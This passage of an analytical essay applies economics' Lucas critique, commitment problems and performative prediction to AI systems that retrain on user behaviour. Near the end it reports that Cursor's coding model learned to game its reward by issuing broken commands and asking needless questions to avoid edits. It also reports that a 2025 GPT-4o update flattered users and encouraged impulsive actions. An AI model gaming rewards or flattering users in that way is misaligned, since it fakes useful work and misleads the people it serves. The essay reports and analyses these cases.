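Jacob Marschak, one of the predecessors Lucas acknowledged, pointed out in 1953 that many decisions don't require knowing every structural parameter, because it is often enough to know some combination of them. Marschak worked at the Cowles Commission, a research group. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) counts the group's ideas about forecasting the effects of untried policies among the main contributions of twentieth-century econometrics.

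In the trust game, for example, someone who values declining at 30 and someone who values it at 20 but dislikes trusting by 10 respond the same way to every $q$. Designers choosing $q$ need only the total of 30. They need to know how that total divides only if they are considering taking points from people who decline.

Expectations and dislikes can combine in the same way. When people trust the AI 17 per cent of the time, the net value of $-12.5$ points is enough to predict the effect of a bonus for trusting. To predict the effect of telling people the AI's true reliability, designers also need to know how much of the $-12.5$ comes from a false belief.

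So it makes sense for designers to start with the decision and then identify the quantities it depends on. This is harder for an AI that adjusts its own policy, because its designers may not know in advance which decisions it will face.

### Small changes and slow learners

Another way to avoid estimating preferences is to keep interventions modest, which economists defend on the grounds that the old model still works as long as people don't notice the change. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) worked out when this is likely.

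In their model, a central bank switches at random between a regime of slow money growth, averaging 3 per cent a year, and one of fast growth, averaging 13 per cent. The public sees how fast money grows but not which regime is in force, and infers the regime by Bayes' rule. An intervention has a direct effect, which is what happens if people go on believing in the old regime, and a second effect that comes from changes in their beliefs. Lucas's critique concerns the second effect.

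The table shows both effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the usual direct effect. The interventions are measured in standard deviations of the bank's ordinary monthly surprises.

| Extra money growth | Direct effect | Effect through beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds, every month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| One-third, every month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Eight, every month for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |

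An intervention's persistence threatens a forecast's accuracy more than its size does. The first and last interventions add up to the same amount. Under the short, large one, people decide almost at once that the regime has changed, but they return to their earlier view when it stops. Under the long, small one, their confidence that the old regime still holds slowly falls from 98 to 4 per cent, and this change in beliefs cancels the whole gain in output.

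How much an intervention shifts beliefs also depends on how different people think the alternative regime could be. When Leeper and Zha replaced the two regimes with ones closer to American experience, averaging 6.4 and 9.4 per cent, the long intervention hardly moved beliefs. As a rule of thumb, they propose calling an intervention modest if its direct effect stays well within two standard deviations of what the existing regime normally produces. By this test, many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest.

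The same test applies to an AI. Suppose it has been reciprocating 25 per cent of the time and the designers raise this to 30 per cent. Over 20 encounters, a person would see on average 6 favourable results instead of 5, which would not be unusual. The difference reaches two standard deviations after 300 encounters, which would take almost six years for someone who uses the AI once a week and a month for someone who uses it ten times a day. If 300 people pooled their results, they would have the same evidence after one encounter each.

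For this reason the argument applies poorly to widely used AI systems. Their users gather and share evidence quickly, and the company often announces new versions. The argument is better suited to short experiments, where the policy returns to normal before users' beliefs have changed much. But designers run experiments to choose a lasting policy, and a brief trial measures only the policy's direct effect on behaviour, not the added effect of users changing their beliefs once the policy is adopted.

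The policies that designers most want to evaluate may not be modest. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* calculated the interest rates that would have been best for the United States from the start of 2006. The Federal Reserve would have needed large surprises several quarters in a row to achieve them through unannounced changes alone, and the public would probably have stopped being surprised.

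### Using past surprises to predict a new rule

Economists have found a way to account for changing expectations without a full structural model. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) proved that past deviations from an old policy rule can predict the effects of a new one, if people respond only to what the policy maker does now and is expected to do later. For example, people must respond in the same way to an expected interest rate of 4 per cent next year whether it comes from a rule or from a one-off decision.

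An example shows why announcements are essential. A tutoring AI gives a student an extra hour of help in the week after a poor test, and its designers are considering a second extra hour the week after that. In the past, when the AI gave an extra hour without warning, the student studied alone for 30 minutes less that week. When it promised the hour a week ahead, the student put off work and studied alone for 20 minutes less in the week of the promise, then 30 minutes less in the week of the help.

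Under the new rule, the student will know after a poor test that a second hour is coming. The right prediction is the old response plus the response to a promised hour, which means 20 minutes less study in the first week and 30 minutes less in the second. Designers who used only the unannounced hours would miss the 20-minute drop in the first week. McKay and Wolf make this criticism of an older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, which imitates a new rule with a surprise in every period.

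Central banks have a harder problem because their rules react to things that their decisions affect. Suppose the old rule sets the interest rate $i$ according to inflation $\pi$, the new rule is $i = \tilde\varphi\,\pi$, and some disturbance affects the economy for two periods, $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. The economist looks for a surprise today, $\nu_0$, and an announcement today about the next period, $\nu_1$, that together make the new rule hold in both periods:

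$$i_t + a_t\nu_0 + b_t\nu_1 = \tilde\varphi\,(\pi_t + c_t\nu_0 + d_t\nu_1), \qquad t = 0, 1.$$

Here $i_t$ and $\pi_t$ are the responses to the disturbance under the old rule. The coefficients $a_t$ and $c_t$ are the measured effects of a unit surprise on the interest rate and inflation, and $b_t$ and $d_t$ are the effects of a unit announcement. There are two equations and two unknowns. The public learns of both deviations at the start, so it expects the same interest rates as it would under the new rule and behaves the same way.

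With more periods, the method needs more kinds of announcement. McKay and Wolf used two kinds of past surprise in American monetary policy, one short-lived and one gradual, to approximate five alternative rules. The approximation was good for every rule except a fixed interest rate. AI designers could do better because they can create whatever mix of surprises and announcements they need instead of searching history for it, though they would have to do what they announced.

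The condition about what people care about is harder to meet. No household is large enough to affect the interest rate, so each can treat the rate's future path as given. But a user's own actions often determine what an AI does to her next. In the trust game, the AI has nothing to reciprocate unless she trusts it, and a strategic user chooses what to click based on how the AI will react. She is responding to the AI's rule for choosing actions, which no single expected sequence of actions can replace.

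The condition also fails when the policy maker knows more than the public, as McKay and Wolf acknowledge. An AI that gives advice nearly always knows something that the person doesn't. Suppose a medical AI recommends a scan only to patients at high risk, and most of them get one. If the AI begins to recommend scans to everybody, the recommendation is no longer a sign that anything is wrong, and a smaller share of patients will follow it. Responses to surprise recommendations under the old rule couldn't be used to predict this drop, because patients would have taken those recommendations as a sign of danger too.

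Finally, the method assumes that responses are linear, so twice the change has twice the effect. McKay and Wolf recommend it for comparing ways of smoothing out fluctuations, but not for changes that shift the economy's normal state, such as a new inflation target. Trust in an AI is far from linear when people are nearly undecided. Replacing an unreliable AI with a reliable one also shifts the normal state.

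### Predicting a driver with and without a theory

Two sets of computer experiments compare models that contain a theory of behaviour with models that don't. In the first, a simulated robot car has to deal with a simulated human driver. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues gave the robot one of two models of the driver in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (January 2019; HRI stands for human–robot interaction).

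The theory-of-mind model assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of known goals, such as making progress, avoiding collisions and staying in lane, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights. The black-box model is a neural network that predicts the driver's next moves from the recent past and the robot's plan, so it estimates the response function directly.

The robot started behind the driver and earned a high reward for progress, so its best strategy was to nudge the driver aside. When its theory was exactly right, the theory-of-mind model needed about a hundredth of the data that a black-box model did. With the black-box model trained only on recordings, the robot never learned to pass. The black-box model performed nearly as well as the theory-of-mind model once the robot could collect new data while using it.

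Choudhury and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in seven ways so that the theory was wrong.

- With blind spots, excessive caution, a dislike of cars in the blind spot, or weaker control of the car, the theory-of-mind model still did better.
- With a driver who judged distances ahead and to the side differently, the black-box model overtook it after 900 samples.
- With a driver who looked only one step ahead instead of five, it did so after 500.
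- With a driver who panicked and stopped when another car came close behind, the black-box model was far better. The robot using it changed lanes and passed at full speed, while the other robot barely squeezed past.

The researchers also trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The theory-of-mind model did better in every case, including those where its theory was badly wrong.

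In May 2020 Swamy, Schulz and colleagues published a revision with a new task, because in situations like the first one even wrong predictions often led to the right manoeuvre. In the new task, the robot has to merge in front of a driver in the next lane to avoid trucks ahead, and the driver will slow down to make room. The robot with the theory-of-mind model merged from the start. The robot with the black-box model began by waiting for the driver to pass, so it never saw how the driver would react to a merge and never found a reason to try one. Letting it collect its own data therefore no longer helped, and it learned to merge only after the researchers supplied examples from the best possible strategy.

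This time the black-box model never overtook the theory-of-mind model, even with eight kinds of driver whose behaviour contradicted the theory. This was partly luck, because the theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would give way, which made the robot more likely to merge. Merging was the right choice in the long run, but the robot did not plan far enough ahead for its plan to account for that. Swamy and colleagues still expect black-box models to do better in general when they have enough data of the right kind.

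The two versions disagree on which method performs better, but they agree that a theory helps most when data is scarce or the situation is new, and that a flexible model helps most when the theory is badly wrong and the data covers the relevant situations. Like the robot that never merged, designers who have tried only one policy won't benefit from more data unless they also vary what they do. Neither version used human drivers, so the experiments can't show how wrong a theory of real drivers would be.

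### Learned models of an economy under new rules

The second comparison tests Lucas's claim on modern neural networks. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) builds a benchmark from eight simulated economies. The smallest has 11 variables, and the largest, a model developed at the European Central Bank, has 230. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models are the standard structural models in macroeconomics, in which households and firms plan ahead and markets clear.

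Xu trained several kinds of model to predict the next state of each economy from its current state and the coming shocks, then changed the government policy rule. Some models had been trained on data from one rule, and others on the same amount of data from several rules and with larger shocks. The table gives their errors under the changed rule, where 1 is roughly the size of a variable's normal fluctuation. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models.

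| Change of rule | Linear model, one rule | Linear model, several rules | Transformer, one rule | Transformer, several rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Higher and more persistent public spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Stronger response of interest rates to inflation | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
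| The same, in the 230-variable model | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In the public-spending economy, errors under the original rule had been between 0.004 and 0.08, so a model could look excellent under that rule and still fail completely when it changed. The failure was worst where the new rule moved the economy into conditions absent from the data. Models trained on one rule performed fairly well under a stricter interest-rate rule, which kept the economy within its old range.

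Training on data from several rules nearly eliminated the networks' large errors. This supports the reduced-form approach, since the networks had no theory of households or firms. But the training rules covered a range that included the test rule, so the networks did not have to extrapolate. Xu also generated the varied data with the structural model, because no real economy has operated under so many rules. The benchmark includes a test on a withheld range of rules and a comparison with varied data from a source without economic theory, but Xu has not yet run either. Without those results, Xu cannot rule out that the variety of the data alone caused the improvement.

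If variety is what matters, AI designers are better placed than economists to get it, because they can randomise the policies that real users face. They would not have to trust a simulator in conditions where nobody can check it.

When very large shocks hit in this benchmark, a linear approximation of the correct structural model predicted less accurately than a simple neural network trained on data from one rule. Its error was 0.80, compared with about 0.37 for the network.

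### Which policy leaves people better off

A value learner most needs to know which outcomes people prefer, and even a perfect forecast of behaviour leaves this out. Suppose one AI reciprocates trust 90 per cent of the time and lets people who decline to trust it keep their 30 points. Another reciprocates 25 per cent of the time and fines people 45.5 points for declining, which leaves them with a loss of 15.5. Trusting is worth 33 points more than declining in both cases, so people trust both AIs 98 per cent of the time. They average 62.5 points with the first and 17 with the second, but a model that only predicts how often they trust gives no reason to prefer the first, even if its predictions are perfect.

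Rawat and Rust point out that reduced-form models cannot assess how a policy change affects people's welfare. Central banks can partly avoid this problem because the law sets their objectives. McKay and Wolf's method finds the best rule for a given objective, and they say that their results do not address where that objective should come from. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* likewise takes the policy maker's targets as known. A value learner has no such mandate because it is trying to learn the objective.

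The natural reply is to measure how people fare under each policy, or to ask them. In a randomised trial of the two AIs, the designers could count points and see the difference between 62.5 and 17 without any theory of choice. They could also ask people in each group how satisfied they are, or let everyone try both AIs and say which they would rather keep.

This reply is good, and for policies that designers can safely try, it may offer the most reliable method available. Designers must still judge what to measure. Points don't measure how much someone dislikes dealing with the AI, just as hours saved don't measure whether she enjoyed the work. Satisfaction ratings include such things, but people who have adapted to poor treatment may rate it highly, and people who know that their ratings will shape the AI may exaggerate. Letting people choose after trying both policies helps with the first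 problem, unless one of the policies has changed what they want, as the conspiracy videos changed what Bob wanted.

Ratings also have to come from people who have lived under the policy. To evaluate an untried policy this way, designers would need to predict its ratings, which depend on expectations as much as other behaviour does. Someone used to an AI that cheats three times in four may be delighted with one that cheats half the time, while someone used to a reliable AI would be appalled by it. A model fitted to the first person's ratings would be bad at predicting the second person's.

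## What happens when the AI is retrained on behaviour it has caused

Many AI systems learn in a loop. A company deploys a model, records how people respond, fits a new model to the records and deploys that one. Each new model therefore learns from behaviour that the previous model's policy influenced. The loop can settle into a state where the model predicts people's behaviour almost perfectly, but only because the AI's own policy keeps producing that behaviour.

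### Two end states in the trust game

Suppose the AI in the trust game reciprocates as often as people trusted it in the previous round. Its designers might consider this fair, since it treats people as they treat it. Each round lasts long enough for people to learn how often the AI now reciprocates, and they choose by the same rule as before, with $\alpha = 8$. The table shows how often they trust the AI.

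| Round | AI starts by reciprocating 25 per cent of the time | AI starts by reciprocating 60 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 3 | 5 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Eventually | 3 per cent | 99 per cent |

The tipping point is about 36.6 per cent. An AI that starts at 36 per cent ends up with almost no trust, and one that starts at 37 per cent ends up with almost complete trust.

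When trust is low, people average 29 points per encounter, slightly less than the 30 they would get by never dealing with the AI. When trust is high, they average 69. If the AI gets 100 points whenever it keeps everything, it also does better when trust is high, averaging 70 points instead of 32.

In both end states, the AI correctly predicts how many people trust it, 3 per cent in one and 99 per cent in the other. But people's preferences are the same in both, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that the AI has learned what they value. A learner that ignored people's expectations would infer that they dislike trusting the AI by 28 points in the first case and like it by 39 in the second.

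The records from the first few rounds could correct this mistake. The log-odds of trust were $-1.56$ when the AI reciprocated 25 per cent of the time and $-2.23$ when it reciprocated 17 per cent of the time. A learner that treats the policy as an input can fit a line through these two points and predict 98 per cent trust at $q = 0.9$. A learner that discards old data after each round loses this information, and once the loop has settled, all the new data comes from a single policy.

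### Stable and optimal models

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. Let $\theta$ be a model and $z$ an observation of what people do. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the probability of each $z$ once the model is in use. In the trust game, $\theta$ is both the predicted rate of trust and the rate at which the AI reciprocates, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the probability that people then trust the AI.

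Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's prediction error. A model $\theta_S$ is *performatively stable* if no other model would fit the data it generates any better:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta\; E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model therefore leaves it unchanged. A model $\theta_O$ is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error after taking its own influence into account:

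$$\theta_O = \arg\min_\theta\; E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The difference is that the first formula keeps the data fixed while comparing models, and the second lets each model generate its own data.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model when $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$, a condition restated in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Here $\varepsilon$ is how much the data changes when the model changes, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the slope of that function can change. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $L$ are equal, so the condition requires the data to change by less than the model does.

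The trust game violates this condition. When about half of people trust the AI, raising $q$ by one percentage point raises trust by about 2.2 points. The game has three stable models, but one is the tipping point, and retraining moves away from it after the slightest disturbance. If people chose more randomly, with $\alpha = 20$, the condition would hold and trust would settle at 76 per cent from any starting point. From $q = 0.25$, it would take 12 rounds to get within one percentage point of that figure. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the feedback approaches the limit.

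Some retraining loops never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which no model is stable and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This can happen when a decision depends on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose a company makes its AI fully reliable after any round in which most people declined to trust it, and lets it keep everything after any round in which most people trusted it. The share of people who trust the AI will then alternate between 99 and 2 per cent.

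Stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, which develops ways to find the optimal model directly. But "optimal" here means only having the lowest prediction error. Suppose technical limits prevent the AI in the trust game from reciprocating more than 70 per cent of the time. The model with the lowest squared error is then $\theta = 0$. When the AI never reciprocates, people's choices are easy to predict because nearly everyone declines to trust it. People would average 29 points with that AI, but 47 if it reciprocated 70 per cent of the time.

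### Separating the AI's influence from the rest

Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a learner can sometimes use the retraining loop to work out how much of people's behaviour the AI caused. The method assumes that behaviour has two parts, one that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and one proportional to the model's prediction.

One of Hardt's examples is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays the most promising videos more prominently. Let $s$ be the watching time due to the video's quality and $k$ the extra time that each predicted minute causes. If the platform predicts $f_t$ minutes in round $t$, retraining gives

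$$f_{t+1} = s + k f_t.$$

Suppose $s$ is 2 minutes, $k$ is 0.5 and the first prediction is 10 minutes. The next two predictions are 7 and 5.5 minutes, and later predictions eventually settle at 4. That prediction is correct, but half of the watching time is due to the platform's promotion. The platform can work this out from the first three predictions. They fell by 3 minutes and then by 1.5, so $k$ is $1.5 / 3 = 0.5$, and $s$ is $7 - 0.5 \times 10 = 2$.

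If $k$ is more than 1, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions during training, which divides each new prediction by $1 + c$, where $c$ is the size of the penalty. With $k = 1.5$ and $c = 2$, the prediction settles at 1.33 minutes for a video with $s = 2$ and at 2.67 minutes for one with $s = 4$. Both predictions are too low, but the better video's is still twice the other's. The ratio stays the same only if promotion has the same effect on every video. If promotion helps some videos more than others, a worse video can end up with the higher prediction.

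The method also requires each new model to be a straight-line function of the one before. Hardt extends the method to some curved responses, but the S-shaped response in the trust game violates this requirement. For the sequence 60, 82 and 97 per cent, the formula predicts that trust will settle at 130 per cent. Designers would have to know roughly how people respond before relying on the method.

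### Retraining faster than people adapt

In the cases so far, people learned each new policy before the AI retrained. Suppose instead that designers raise how often the AI reciprocates from 25 to 60 per cent of the time, and the AI retrains before anyone notices. Only 17 per cent of people trust it, so it starts to reciprocate 17 per cent of the time, and the improvement is lost. If the designers hold the rate at 60 per cent until people expect the AI to reciprocate at least 37 per cent of the time, the loop leads to high trust instead.

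Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) studied the effect of speed in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*. In strategic classification, people change the information an algorithm receives about them in order to get a better decision. In their model, banks decide whom to lend to, and only some applicants would repay. Applicants who would repay can apply as they are or pay to strengthen their application. The others can pay to improve their finances, or pay less to fake an improvement.

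Each bank sets a moderate or a strict threshold. Moderate banks accept everyone who would repay, but also people who fake. Strict banks reject the fakers, but accept good applicants only if they have strengthened their applications. As banks and applicants keep adjusting to each other, strategies that earn more than average become more common.

In the first scenario, half the applicants would repay, and the bank earned 10 units from each repaid loan and lost 50 on each default. From every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried, all the banks became strict, good applicants paid for improvements that they shouldn't have needed, and the others faked without success. The banks then classified everyone correctly. As in the trust game, perfect accuracy doesn't reveal that people could have been better off under another policy.

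A second end state appears if enough applicants would repay. With 85 per cent good applicants and 20 units for a repaid loan, 30 per cent of starting points led to moderate banks, good applicants who applied as they were, and fakers who got loans. This is better for applicants but worse for banks, which earn 9.5 units per applicant instead of 17. When banks adapted five times as fast relative to applicants, 52 per cent of starting points led there, probably because fast banks relax their thresholds while many good applicants have not yet strengthened their applications, and those applicants then have no reason to.

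Faster retraining therefore made the banks' less preferred outcome more likely. But Couto and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tijana Zrnic and others in which faster updating by a single decision maker reduced the risk for both sides. They suggest the results may differ because their own model has many banks. Both results are theoretical, so designers have little basis for a general rule about how often to retrain.

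Other changes mattered more than speed. If moderate banks could detect all faking, 96 per cent of starting points in the first scenario led to moderate banks, honest improvement and no unnecessary costs for good applicants. If strict banks instead told rejected applicants how to qualify, some starting points led to endless cycles in which banks relaxed, applicants faked more, banks became stricter and applicants went back to improving honestly.

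### Choosing a policy afresh or committing to one

Kydland and Prescott (1977) described the same loop in economics in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Economists estimate a model and the government sets its policy based on it. People then change their behaviour, as Lucas had argued, so the economists re-estimate the model and the government changes its policy again. In some of the paper's examples, this process never settled and made the economy less stable. In most, it settled on a policy that was "consistent but suboptimal", meaning the best choice at each moment given what had already happened, but worse than a policy the government could have committed to in advance.

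A consistent policy is like a performatively stable model, because both are chosen without accounting for how they shape people's behaviour. For example, suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth building dams to protect them. People who expect the government to build dams will build houses. The government would avoid this problem if it could commit to building no dams, or if it banned building on the plain.

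Kydland and Prescott applied this reasoning to the Phillips curve. If the government takes people's expectations as given, a little extra inflation always seems worthwhile because it lowers unemployment. But people anticipate the extra inflation, so inflation rises without lowering unemployment.

In the trust game, an AI that chooses whatever earns it the most points at that moment keeps everything once someone has trusted it, because that earns 100 points and reciprocating earns 70. People come to expect this, so only 2 per cent trust it and it averages 32 points. If it could commit to reciprocating every time, 99 per cent would trust it and it would average 70.

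The problem can arise even if the AI isn't selfish. Suppose an AI tutor gives equal weight to every student's interests. Passing an exam is worth 10 points to a student, and the effort of revising early takes away 3. If she doesn't revise, the tutor can still get her through on the last evening, but this uses time worth 5 points to other students. On that evening, helping her is the right choice because the net gain is 5 points. She expects the help, so she doesn't revise. If the tutor could commit to giving no last-minute help, she would revise, and the net gain would be 7. Retraining wouldn't reveal this, because in every record from the last evening, helping was worthwhile.

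Fischer (1988) explains that this argument mattered to economists because, until 1977, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule, since a government with discretion could always choose whatever the rule would have required. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that the problem arises even when all households are identical. Kydland and Prescott attribute it to a missing mechanism rather than to short-sightedness: nothing makes future policy makers consider how expectations of their choices affect what people do now.

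Governments usually break promises deliberately, but retraining can change an AI's behaviour without anyone deciding to change it. A developer that wanted to commit its AI to a behaviour would therefore have to constrain the training process. For example, it could put the promised behaviour in a fixed rule that training cannot alter, or require every new version to pass a test of that behaviour before release.

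People would also need evidence that the developer was keeping its promise. Users who avoid the AI never see how it would have treated them, so an outside auditor with access to each version might convince them better than their own experience. The developer would have to lose more than it gained by breaking the promise, perhaps through refunds written into a contract or penalties set by law. Otherwise, people with a reason to hide their preferences from the AI will keep doing so.

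A developer that commits to a bad policy is stuck with it, so it makes sense to commit to something narrow and leave the rest open to revision. In the trust game, it would be enough for the developer to promise that the AI will reciprocate at least 90 per cent of the time, however few people trusted it in the last round. If people believed this, at least 98 per cent would trust the AI whatever had happened before.

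### Language models updated on user feedback

Some developers now repeat this cycle several times a day. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, retrains its Composer model on billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version. In about five hours, it converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. According to Daily Dose of DS, which dates Cursor's description of the system to March 2026, these reactions include whether users kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.

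A summary by daily.dev reports that users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits, sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3 per cent less. It also reports that the model learned to earn reward without doing the work, by issuing broken commands to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits.

Cursor used a similar loop for Tab, its model that suggests code as people type. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted suggestions at a 28 per cent higher rate. If people wrote the same amount of code as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Most of the improvement therefore came from not making suggestions people would have rejected. That interrupts users less, but it isn't evidence that the accepted suggestions were better. We also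 can't tell from the figures how much of the change came from users adapting to the tool.

Measures like these can even favour the worse model. In an example from *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026), 100 people try each of two models, starting with a routine email. Both models write a usable email 90 per cent of the time, but the new model's emails are more often excellent. People who get an excellent email then ask for something difficult, people who get one that is merely usable make another routine request, and the rest stop.

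| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Success on difficult requests | 30 per cent | 70 per cent |
| People whose second request is difficult | 10 | 80 |
| Success on all second requests | 83 per cent | 72 per cent |

The new model does at least as well on both easy and hard requests, but its overall success rate is lower because people trust it with more of the hard ones. A retraining loop that rewarded overall success would favour the old model, and could also reward steering people towards easy requests. A trial may also miss the new model's improvement at first, if people learned from the old model not to make the hard requests that would reveal it.

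An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 shows how feedback can mislead a developer. The update added people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In a follow-up post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model was slightly off, but favourable ratings from users in trials persuaded the company to release it. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

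There is also evidence that people carry habits from one version of a model to the next. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 people who used ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. Most settled into a way of phrasing their requests within three to five sessions, and early wording was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a new user's. A developer that retrains within hours of an update will therefore learn from a mix of old habits and experiments with phrasing.

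These people chose when to switch, so something other than the new model may have caused the change. The study also measured how they phrased their requests rather than what they wanted.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the topics people wrote about in the same collection of chats to test whether models that learn people's beliefs and repeat them back make those beliefs more uniform. In the paper's theoretical model, people treat the AI as independent evidence although it has learned from them, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. If the feedback is strong enough, the group becomes confident in a false belief. With 100 people and one AI, this happens once the people and the AI each give the other's reports more than a tenth of the weight they give their own evidence.

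Qiu and colleagues could test three version changes in the chats, and after each one the range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages began to narrow faster. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage, because other events around the same dates could have affected what people wrote.

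No published study seems to have followed the whole loop in a deployed language model, in which people adapt to one version, the next version is trained on their behaviour, and people then respond to that version. A developer could study this by keeping a random group of users on the old version while the others get the new one, and recording which tasks each group attempts. It could then test both versions on both sets of tasks. This would separate changes in the model's ability from changes in what people ask of it, but it would not show whether people were asking for what they wanted or only for what they had learned to expect.
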